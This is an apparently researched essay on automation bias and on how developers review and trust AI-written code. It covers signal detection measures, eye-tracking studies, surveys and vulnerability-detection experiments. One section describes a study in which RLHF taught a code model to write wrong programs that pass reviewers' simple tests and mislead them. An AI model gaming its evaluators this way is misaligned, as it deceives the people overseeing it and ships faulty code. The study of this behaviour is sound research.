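In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two mistakes that people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. In an error of commission, they follow the aid without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. A developer makes the first mistake by forgetting about symbolic links because the assistant's code ignores them, and the second by keeping the assistant's MD5 code after a warning that it is insecure.

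Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave the button to press. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

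| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one person resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed every one. The aided group still did better overall, because it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would have given no overall benefit if it had failed on about a fifth of events, assuming people relied on it just as much. A code assistant can likewise improve a program overall while adding flaws of the kinds it handles badly.

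The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. They guessed it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time in each respect, when it was right 94 per cent of the time. Many programmers also have doubts about AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey, 65 per cent of reviewers initially trusted AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) less than human-written ones. Similar doubts did not stop Skitka's students from following about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions.

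*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found that complacency, or checking an automated system too little, occurs when other tasks compete for attention. A developer who is typing while completions appear faces more of this competition than someone who is only reviewing code, though this older research included neither case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. Replacing insecure code nearly always takes more work than keeping it, as the students who gave up on bcrypt found.

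Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. A company policy that makes developers answerable for AI-written code could therefore have little effect.

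When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias, they made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission, and working in pairs reduced neither. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training can't prevent automation bias. That seems too pessimistic for errors of commission, because a trained person can check an instruction that is on the screen. But nothing prompts a check when an aid fails to show a warning, or when a piece of code lacks a security measure.

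### Ability and leniency

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell flawed code from sound code from how readily they object. It needs two numbers. H is the share of flawed code that a reviewer flags, and F is the share of sound code that the same reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then:

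d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that check other models' work. It explains d′ as how different flawed and sound work look to the checker, and c as the checker's threshold between accepting and rejecting work. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell flawed code from sound code. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting code, and a negative c towards rejecting it.

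Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 pieces of code, 20 of them flawed. For the strict reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference, d′, is 1.37, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, or 0.16.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code flagged (H) | 70% | 40% |
| Sound code flagged (F) | 20% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.95 |
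| Flaws let through, of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms, of 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Correct judgements, of 100 | 78 | 84 |

The two reviewers are almost equally able to tell flawed code from secure code, but the lenient one lets through twice as many flaws. A course on recognising vulnerabilities would not address that difference. The lenient reviewer also makes more correct judgements overall, so a manager who ranked reviewers by accuracy would prefer that reviewer.

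Whether a reviewer is *too* lenient depends on how common flaws are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well job candidates use AI, gives the standard rule. If only the costs of mistakes matter, it reduces to:

β = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed flaw)

The reviewer should flag code when flawed code is at least β times as likely as sound code to produce the evidence. The best c is ln(β)/d′ if the evidence from each kind of code follows a normal curve of the same width, as the theory usually assumes.

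If both mistakes cost the same, the lenient reviewer above is nearly ideal. With 20 per cent of the code flawed, β is 4, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.4 should have a c of 0.99. But a missed vulnerability usually costs far more than a second look at sound code. If it costs ten times as much, the best policy changes completely, and it changes again if a better model makes fewer mistakes:

| Share of code flawed | Best c | Flaws caught | Sound code flagged | Flaws let through per 100 pieces |
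|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.65 | 91% | 48% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 60% | 12% | 2.0 |

The model makes a quarter as many flawed suggestions, yet slightly more flaws get through review, even though the reviewer follows the best policy in both cases. The only benefit is the time saved, because false alarms fall from about 39 to 12. Real reviewers don't calculate β, and they rarely know what share of the code is flawed, but the calculation shows that it can be sensible to review less strictly when a tool is more reliable.

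### An experiment that measured both

Most experiments on AI-written code don't report how often people reject sound code. Those with control groups count the flaws in finished programs. Those with planted flaws show people the insecure suggestion without a sound version to compare it with, so someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Sandoval and colleagues did log rejected suggestions, but people can reject a suggestion for reasons other than thinking the code is flawed.

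In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. The researchers asked the programmers whether each assertion described the function correctly.

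Participants flagged 49 per cent of the wrong assertions and 26 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. They leaned towards accepting assertions, but their poor ability to tell wrong ones from correct ones was the bigger problem. With the same d′ and no such lean, they would have caught only 62 per cent of the wrong assertions and flagged 38 per cent of the correct ones. These figures pool everyone's answers, which tends to make d′ look a little lower than it is for a typical person. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

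One function took two lists and returned the values found in both, sorted and without duplicates. This was its wrong assertion, where `ret` is the function's result:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The wrong assertion gives [1, 1] as the expected result because it keeps both 1s from the first list, so it raises an error. Only 10 per cent of people caught the mistake, while 92 per cent accepted the correct assertion for the same function. For a function about matching parentheses, 82 per cent rejected the wrong assertion, but the same percentage rejected the correct one.

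In both cases d′ is close to zero. People accepted nearly everything for one function and rejected nearly everything for the other, almost regardless of which assertion was right. These were among the most extreme of the 26 functions, and the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 10 to 17 people. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's leniency varies with how the code looks.

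Kaufman and colleagues then had ten more programmers think aloud through 50 judgements. The programmers often compared the assertion with the function's description, clause by clause, which worked well when the description listed a requirement that the assertion had left out. They tried an input that might break the assertion in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged it wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a doubt they already had. In the main experiment, participants took longer on average to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds).

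None of these mistakes concerned security, which is probably harder to judge this way. Descriptions of a program's functions rarely mention attackers, so a clause-by-clause comparison gives people no reason to doubt the code. Without such a reason, many never test it with unusual input.

### Comments, tidy code and other reasons to believe

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read or familiar. Many suspect that AI-written code gains trust in the same way, because it is usually neatly laid out with sensible names and comments, but the evidence from programming is patchy.

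The best evidence concerns comments. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a puzzle in JavaScript unaided, then gave them a solution from ChatGPT 4, with comments for only some of them. Those who got comments used significantly more of the solution's code. But all the solutions were correct, so using more of them was a good idea, and the experiment can't show whether comments hide flaws. The researchers added the unaided attempt because many people in pilot tests had copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem.

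Li and colleagues report that Börstler and Paech found programmers rated code as more readable when it had comments, regardless of the comments' quality. Kaufman and colleagues tested how comments affect judgement by attaching comments of different quality to the assertions in their study. Accurate comments did not improve people's judgement, although people spent longer on those assertions than on ones without comments.

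People made significantly more mistakes with vague comments than with accurate ones, yet they were more confident than with no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). For the function that compares two lists, one vague comment described the result as sorted and drawn from both lists but left out that it had no duplicates. These results match what fluency would predict, as the comment made the code feel understood without making it easier to judge.

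The evidence that tidy style helps code escape scrutiny is indirect. In an eye-tracking experiment by Park and colleagues, reviewers spent less time looking at code that avoided deep nesting, and the correctness of the logic made no difference to their total review time. Tidy code was therefore quicker to read, but that doesn't establish that people accept more of its flaws. The evidence that familiar libraries have this effect comes from remarks such as one by the Stanford participant who trusted code because it used library functions.

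Explanations can also raise trust in an AI that reviews code, which is useful only if the AI's comments are reliable. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), trust averaged 3.99 out of 5 when explanations were attached to specific code changes, and 3.41 in the least trusted format.

Developers may accept some suggestions for reasons that have little to do with the particular code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyses logs of accepted and rejected suggestions. The accepted ones tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. Those developers may judge suggestions more leniently, or the tool may suit their work and give them better suggestions. To tell which, researchers would again need to know how many of the suggestions were sound.

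### Programs that pass the reviewer's tests

Passing tests can persuade people to accept code that is hard to read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to produce them.

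In a pilot, the researchers noticed that people judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. So they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

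Training barely improved the model's ability to solve the problems, but the share of its wrong programs that the students approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to laziness. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes than before (p = 0.049).

Before the model was trained, its wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that students tried. One of these passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's wrong answer to the same problem passed 58 per cent. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so students couldn't easily follow the logic and relied on testing instead. Fluency can't explain why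 these programs were more convincing, because they were harder to read than the untrained model's.

The overall error rates, 31.3 per cent before the model's training and 45.7 per cent after, allow a rough estimate of d′ and c. If between a fifth and a half of the programs were correct, d′ fell from about 0.9 to between 0.2 and 0.4, while c stayed close to zero. The estimate is rough partly because the approval rates for wrong programs cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Right and wrong programs had become harder to tell apart with the tests the students used, but the students hadn't become much more lenient. Asking them to be more suspicious would mostly have made them reject more correct programs.

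The experiment is weaker evidence about how models behave after ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems, especially in a separate part where models answered questions about long stories. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they fixed this in one version of the task and switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate, and they no longer saw the model exploit the reward.

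In the programming part, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human judgements, so the result for the ten students stands, whatever caused the model to write that way. Wen and colleagues also trained a version to pass the full set of tests, and its incorrect programs misled people far less often.

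Developers who submit insecure code once their tests pass are in much the same position as these students.

### Where reviewers look

If people were simply complacent about AI-written code, they would look at it less. Researchers can check this with eye trackers, which record fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Long fixations mean more time spent on the code, and short saccades suggest close, line-by-line reading.

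Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, found that programmers looked at code for less time when working with GitHub Copilot (585 milliseconds on the measure of total time) than when working with a human partner (696 when they typed and 664 when they advised the person typing). This is consistent with complacency, but there are other possible explanations. Programmers naturally watch their own typing, and they may follow a partner's code closely to discuss it. The code also differed between the conditions.

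Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) removed that last difference in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of human-written code from open-source projects. Some passages carried a label saying that CodeForgeAI, a fictional company chatbot, had generated them from a given prompt. Each passage had the label for some participants but not others, so only the apparent author changed.

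People spent more time on the labelled code, about 5 seconds (a third) more for a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60 per cent) more for a more complex 25-line one. They spent no meaningful extra time on very short passages. The length of their eye jumps did not change, so they apparently read no more closely, even though many said they had been more thorough.

The researchers had added faults to the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but people naturally keep looking at a bug once they have noticed it. Wen's students spent more time and made more mistakes, and Kaufman's programmers spent longer on assertions with accurate comments but judged them no better.

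According to Khojah and colleagues, two older experiments also found that people look differently at code they believe a machine wrote. In Bertram and colleagues' experiment, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a patch was automated. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, programmers who knew that code came from an AI searched more and switched between code and comments more often.

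Simple complacency doesn't fit most of the eye-tracking results. It may still describe people who accept completions while writing their own code, because they are also attending to other work. Reviewers who see an "AI-generated" label and have nothing else to do seem, if anything, to pay more attention, but they have difficulty because of what they check the code against.

What practitioners check depends partly on what they expect of AI. Twelve of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and looked at style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. One of the 20 who reported no change still described taking "a glance to see if it is doing something absolutely stupid" and otherwise relying on the tests.

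Seven people treated the prompt in the label as a requirement, repeatedly comparing the code with it. That is a sensible way to find where a model has misinterpreted its instructions, but it probably would not have caught the insecure `/safedir` function from the Stanford experiment, which handled any ordinary path as its prompt required.

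## Whether assistants cause the overconfidence

Assistant users in the Stanford experiment rated their code as more secure than the control group did, and people often cite this as evidence that AI makes developers overconfident. That conclusion combines three claims: that developers overrate the security of their code with or without AI, that those with an assistant overrate it more, and that the assistant causes the difference. Researchers can't assume the last claim outside a randomised experiment, because overconfident people may be keener to use assistants. There is good evidence that developers in general overrate their code, but much less for the other two claims.

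### Measuring overconfidence

The most direct way to measure overconfidence is to ask developers how likely each of their programs is to be secure, and then check the programs:

calibration gap = mean stated probability of being secure − share actually secure

If a group's answers average 80 per cent and 30 per cent of its programs are secure, the gap is 50 points. An assistant could change that gap in several ways, as these invented results show:

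| Invented case | Mean stated probability | Share secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Assistant raises confidence | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Assistant makes code less secure | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Assistant raises both | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A gap of 60 points can therefore arise without the assistant making anyone more confident, if the code gets worse and people don't notice. In that case, a company would need a better assistant or better checks, and telling its developers to be humble would do little for the code. An assistant can also make people more confident but less *over*confident, if the code improves by more than their confidence rises.

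An average can also hide poor judgement. Suppose two developers each write ten programs, five of them secure, and estimate the chance that each program is secure. One says 50 per cent every time. The other says 90 per cent for each insecure program and 10 per cent for each secure one. Both average 50 per cent, which matches the share of programs that are secure, so both have a gap of zero even though the second developer misjudged every program.

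*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists two measures that avoid this problem, both common in research on the confidence of AI models. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for secure and 0 for insecure. Lower scores are better, and the first developer scores 0.25 while the second scores 0.81. The expected calibration error groups judgements by stated confidence, finds the gap at each level and averages the sizes of the gaps. It is zero for the first developer and 90 points for the second.

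Experiments with assistants have mostly used agreement scales, which measure calibration only roughly. One person may tick "agree" when 60 per cent sure and another only when 95 per cent sure. Researchers can still compare the ratings of randomly assigned groups, as long as both groups understand the statement the same way.

### Two security tasks with and without Copilot

The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues is useful to compare with the Stanford one because it used almost the same statement, "I believe that I solved this task securely". The 44 participants were professional developers hired through the website Freelancer. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers randomised which task each developer did with Copilot, and in what order. They gave participants two hours in total and told them that the code's security would be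 evaluated.

One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The other was to write the login step for a desktop program that counts a user's unread Gmail messages. The login step used OAuth, which lets a program access someone's account without learning the password.

Two reviewers checked all the code that worked or needed only minor repairs, and none of it was fully secure. On the connection task, nobody in either group wrote code to check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. Without that check, an attacker who holds a genuine certificate for a different address can pose as the server. On the Gmail task, every program lacked PKCE, a safeguard against attackers using an intercepted login code.

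Most participants nevertheless believed their code was secure. Converting the published percentages into people gives these counts, with 22 people in each row:

| Task | Fully working code | Disagreed that it was secure | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, no AI | 22 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Connection, Copilot | 22 | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Gmail, no AI | 10 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Gmail, Copilot | 20 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

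Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. With Copilot, participants agreed less often that the code was secure on the connection task and more often on the Gmail task. Across both tasks, they agreed in 31 of 44 ratings with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. But with so few participants, the 95 per cent interval around that zero difference is roughly 19 percentage points either way, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

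Fewer people admitted that their code was insecure when they had Copilot (3 of 44, against 8 of 44 without it). This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a difference this large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2, treating all ratings as independent). Five of the eight admissions also came from the Gmail task without AI, where 12 of the 22 people didn't get their code fully working. Some of those five may have been reporting unfinished code, since people who haven't solved a task can hardly agree that they solved it securely.

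The connection task gives a cleaner comparison because everyone's code worked. On that task, the Copilot users seemed slightly less sure, mainly because seven of them chose the neutral answer, compared with two people without AI. Perhaps they hesitated to vouch for code they hadn't written. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

The Stanford researchers compared confidence only among people with insecure answers, which undoes the random assignment even though it seems to hold security constant. People who write insecure code unaided may have struggled and know it, while a competent programmer can get the same flaw from an assistant and have no reason for doubt. The Copilot experiment avoids this problem on the connection task because all 44 answers were insecure, so the researchers didn't need to select a subset.

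However, such a strict standard makes developers in both groups look more overconfident. On the connection task, the missing certificate check was enough to fail everyone, including anyone who had done the rest well. The reviewers also marked down 37 of the 44 programs for using an outdated version of the protocol or not specifying one, though leaving it unspecified is dangerous only if the default is old. A developer who missed one check and one whose code accepted any certificate (as three people's did) both count as wrong if they call their code secure, but the second is much more mistaken.

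### Asking Copilot about security

Two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert. Copilot first wrote code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use, and fixed the problem when the developer asked it to double-check the security. The other participant asked for a security review of working Gmail code, received several recommendations and finished the task without acting on the one about storing login credentials safely.

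Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the participants' chats and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases, but added the missing certificate check in only 42 per cent. For the Gmail task, it gave sensible advice about protecting secrets but never mentioned PKCE. A developer who asked for this review would often have got better code that was still insecure, and would probably have been more confident in it. The researchers ran these reviews after the experiment, so no one rated the revised code.

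### Overconfidence before assistants

Developers overrated their code's security before they had AI to help them write it. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 developers to write code that stores a password for an app's login system. The instructions didn't mention security and said only that the developer's boss trusted their judgement. The researchers scored the answers on the 7-point scale from the earlier password experiments, where 6 meant good industry practice.

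Sixty-two per cent of participants scored zero, and only two reached 6. Asking people to write a plan first raised the average score from 0.47 to 1.03. The gain was statistically significant, but most passwords were still poorly protected.

Hallett and colleagues also asked people why they had written their code that way. Some cited experience or best practice. Others said that their code had limitations or that they knew no other method. The first group's average security score was 0.79 and the second's was 0.63, a smaller gap than one would expect if confidence were a good guide to security. The researchers concluded that roughly a third of all the developers were overconfident. One had used MD5 without a salt and explained that "my friend who is into cybersecurity told me about this". Developers evidently trusted other people's code because the source seemed knowledgeable before AI assistants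 existed.

The "third" is a rough estimate, because the researchers inferred it from short explanations and didn't ask anyone how secure the code was. They also accepted sketches of code, so a developer who wrote only "hash the password" earned one point, even if they would have used bcrypt in a real program. Most participants (107 of 138) said they had little or no experience with cryptography.

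Some of the developers knew more about security than their code showed. One stored the password as plain text but, when the researchers asked about possible threats, described a method that would have scored at least 3. Questions about security prompted five people, including this one, to voice doubts they hadn't had while programming. Asking people to rate their code's security may also raise doubts, in which case the ratings understate how confident people were when they accepted the code.

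Jost and colleagues cite another study that predates AI assistants. In it, Nadi and colleagues found that developers had trouble using Java's cryptography libraries even though they felt confident about choosing the right cryptographic concepts.

AI assistants may still add to developers' overconfidence, but a survey of assistant users alone can't show this, however overconfident they are. Because 31 of 44 developers working without AI also vouched for their code, a similar figure for assistant users is no evidence that the assistant causes overconfidence.

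### How an assistant might raise confidence

Assistants could plausibly make developers overconfident. Developers who write code by hand get stuck, look things up and make choices, any of which can alert them to a gap in their knowledge. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers remove these signs of difficulty, so people check less and accept more. Much of that research concerns students, and the review covers heavy or unreflective use of AI, so it may apply less to professionals who are trying to write secure code.

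The Copilot experiment partly tests this idea. On the connection task, people with Copilot finished in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 without it, but they weren't more confident. On the Gmail task, Copilot cut the average from 62 minutes to 23, and people who had it were more confident. But it also doubled the number of people with working code, which is a good reason to feel surer of having solved the task. If ease alone made people confident, Copilot should have raised confidence on the connection task too, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

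The assistant's tone might also contribute to developers' overconfidence. Some professionals interviewed for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann et al., 2024) complained that assistants always sound confident, even when a suggestion is wrong or insecure, and wanted them to express uncertainty as a colleague would.

An experiment to separate these causes would have to hold the code constant. Researchers could take a set of programs, some secure and some with a known flaw, and randomly vary whether a participant gets each one from an assistant, a web page or a colleague. If participants estimated the probability that each program was secure, any difference in the calibration gap would come from their confidence, because the share of secure programs would be the same in every group. The experiment would not cover code that people write themselves, which may feel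 more secure simply because it is familiar.

### Distrust in surveys and interviews

Many developers say they don't trust AI, which is evidence against the idea that assistants make them overconfident by winning their trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which drew about 49,000 responses, 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it, including 3 per cent who trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

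The 2026 results look very different. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts the share with some level of trust at 87 per cent, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but much of that rise may come from a change in the question. The new answers let people say *when* they trust AI output:

| Answer (14,304 people) | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
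| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI | 0.5% |

Someone who is wary of AI but uses its code after checking it could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and the top answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Distrust also doesn't stop people from using the tools. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

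Stack Overflow has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells data to AI developers, and Google has a more direct interest. *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from Google's own 2025 survey of software professionals. In that survey, 24 per cent trusted AI a lot or a great deal and 30 per cent trusted it a little or not at all, yet 59 per cent said it had improved the quality of their code.

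Jost and colleagues asked specifically about security, which none of these surveys did. The freelancers in their experiment rated their trust in Gemini to write secure code at about 4 out of 7, with no significant difference between the free and paid versions.

Interviews by Klemmer and colleagues give a better idea of how developers act on their distrust. Between July 2023 and March 2024, they spoke to 27 software professionals, including eight security experts. Most mistrusted AI suggestions, and most also used assistants daily, including for security work. Almost all said they read the code before using it, and many then ran it. But most cared more about whether the code worked than whether it was secure, and one didn't check security at all.

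Few of the interviewees had noticed security problems in the code they got from AI. They may have been good at filtering the suggestions, or they may have missed flaws that caused no visible trouble. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, a review of 35 surveys of assistant users, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) took these interviews as a sign that developers may overestimate their ability to spot flaws. The interviews can't show whether they do, because the interviewers didn't inspect anyone's code. When a security researcher asks, people may also exaggerate how carefully they check.

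Direct observation supports some of what they said. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who treated suggestions as drafts and repeatedly reviewed and changed them. But in a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh by Latif, Raihan and colleagues, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only a quarter said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, though people who read less may also use more AI code and so have more chances to accept one.

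### Accepting code from a tool one distrusts

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from acceptance, which is a behaviour. The two needn't match. A survey question about trust covers everything a tool might produce, whereas a developer deciding whether to keep a suggestion is judging one piece of code, which they have often just seen work.

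For ordinary bugs, a developer who generally distrusts an assistant can still reasonably trust a suggestion that passes a test. Suppose the developer believes that 40 of every 100 suggestions contain a bug, and that a quick test catches nine in ten of those. Four buggy suggestions will pass along with the 60 good ones, so only 4 of the 64 that pass, or about 6 per cent, will have a bug.

Now suppose that the 40 suggestions have security flaws instead, and the same test exposes only one flaw in 20. Then 38 flawed suggestions pass along with the 60 good ones. The chance that a passing suggestion is flawed is 38 in 98, or about 39 per cent, barely lower than the 40 per cent chance before the test. A developer who thinks of all flaws as one kind of problem will feel about 94 per cent sure of code that has a 61 per cent chance of being secure.

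Oh and colleagues' survey suggested that many developers think of AI's faults mainly as code that doesn't work. The distrustful students among the 61 surveyed for *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) also complained mostly of frequent errors and trouble with complex tasks, though they were asked only about whether the code functions properly. The most popular answer in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, "When I can easily verify it", carries the same risk, because developers can often easily verify only whether the code works.

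Developers can also distrust an assistant while being very confident in their own skills. A developer who expects an assistant to make mistakes, and also expects to catch them, has no reason to reject code that looks fine after a review. The professionals Klemmer and colleagues interviewed rated their own secure development skills higher than earlier samples of freelancers had (55 points on average, against 24). Many of them were security experts, so some of that confidence was probably justified. Many of the interviewees also worried that other developers would trust AI blindly.

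Some of them did not distrust short snippets, because they thought security problems would be easier to spot in one or that a snippet was too small to have any. One said of the few lines he usually generated, "Those are small functions; they don't have security concerns at all." But even a single line can be insecure, for example if it hashes a password with MD5 or builds a database query that is open to injection.

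## Whether experience helps people catch flaws

Whether experienced developers are better at catching flaws in AI-written code depends on what kind of experience they have. Someone who has programmed for 20 years may never have studied security, and even someone who has may not know a library-specific risk, such as that Java's ordinary YAML loader can create unintended objects. Reviewing other people's code is a separate skill, which a good programmer may have practiced little. Researchers often record only years of programming and treat that as a measure of all these kinds of experience.

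The best evidence on what reviewers catch comes from experiments with known vulnerabilities in human-written code, mostly from before AI assistants were common.

### What reviewers find

In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the reviewers probably differed in how readily they objected to code as well as in how well they could judge it.

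Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite that experiment as a sign that manual review finds few flaws, and set out to learn why. They had 146 people, mostly professional developers, review a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions didn't mention security. At random, 80 people got a version open to SQL injection, and 66 got one that accepted a quantity without checking that it was in a sensible range. This invented example has the same kind of flaw:

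```python
def book_vacation(employee, days):
    if days > employee.days_left:
        raise ValueError("Not enough days left")
    employee.days_left -= days
```

The function rejects a request for too many days, but it accepts a request for −5 days. Subtracting −5 then gives the employee five extra days.

Of the 80 people with the SQL version, 52 (65 per cent) reported the flaw, compared with 14 of 66 (21 per cent) for the unchecked quantity. (The paper's text gives 18 per cent for the quantity, which doesn't match its table.) The share who found the flaw was about three times as high for the SQL version. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is the odds ratio.

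Of the same 66 people, 37 found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also added to the code, so carelessness doesn't explain why so few caught the quantity flaw. More likely, they missed it because an unchecked number looks like any other number, whereas a database query built by joining pieces of text is a well-known warning sign.

The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let people who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity flaw did. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Everyone who looked again had been warned, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look itself.

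The follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided that problem by giving separate groups different instructions. In it, 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code hashed passwords with MD5 and, if a database query failed, wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. One group got ordinary instructions, and the other three learned that the researchers were interested in security. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist based on OWASP's review guide.

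| Instructions | Found MD5 | Found the password in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 7 of 33 (21%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| The same, with a 22-question checklist | 20 of 35 (57%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| The same, with 7 questions chosen for this code | 28 of 41 (68%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but the checklists added no significant benefit. With the shorter checklist, detection of the MD5 flaw could have been anywhere from 13 percentage points worse to 28 better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. That checklist covered both flaws, but more than half of the people who had it missed the password in the log. A reviewer whose checklist mentions sensitive data in error messages still has to work out what each message will contain.

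All the code in both experiments had flaws, so these detection rates don't show how often the same people would object to sound code. A reminder about security probably also makes reviewers quicker to object.

### Knowledge that goes unused

Comparing reviews with and without a reminder gives a rough idea of how many people could have caught a flaw but didn't think to look for it:

| Flaw | Found without a reminder | Found only with one | Missed even with one |
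|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| MD5 | 21% | 40% | 39% |
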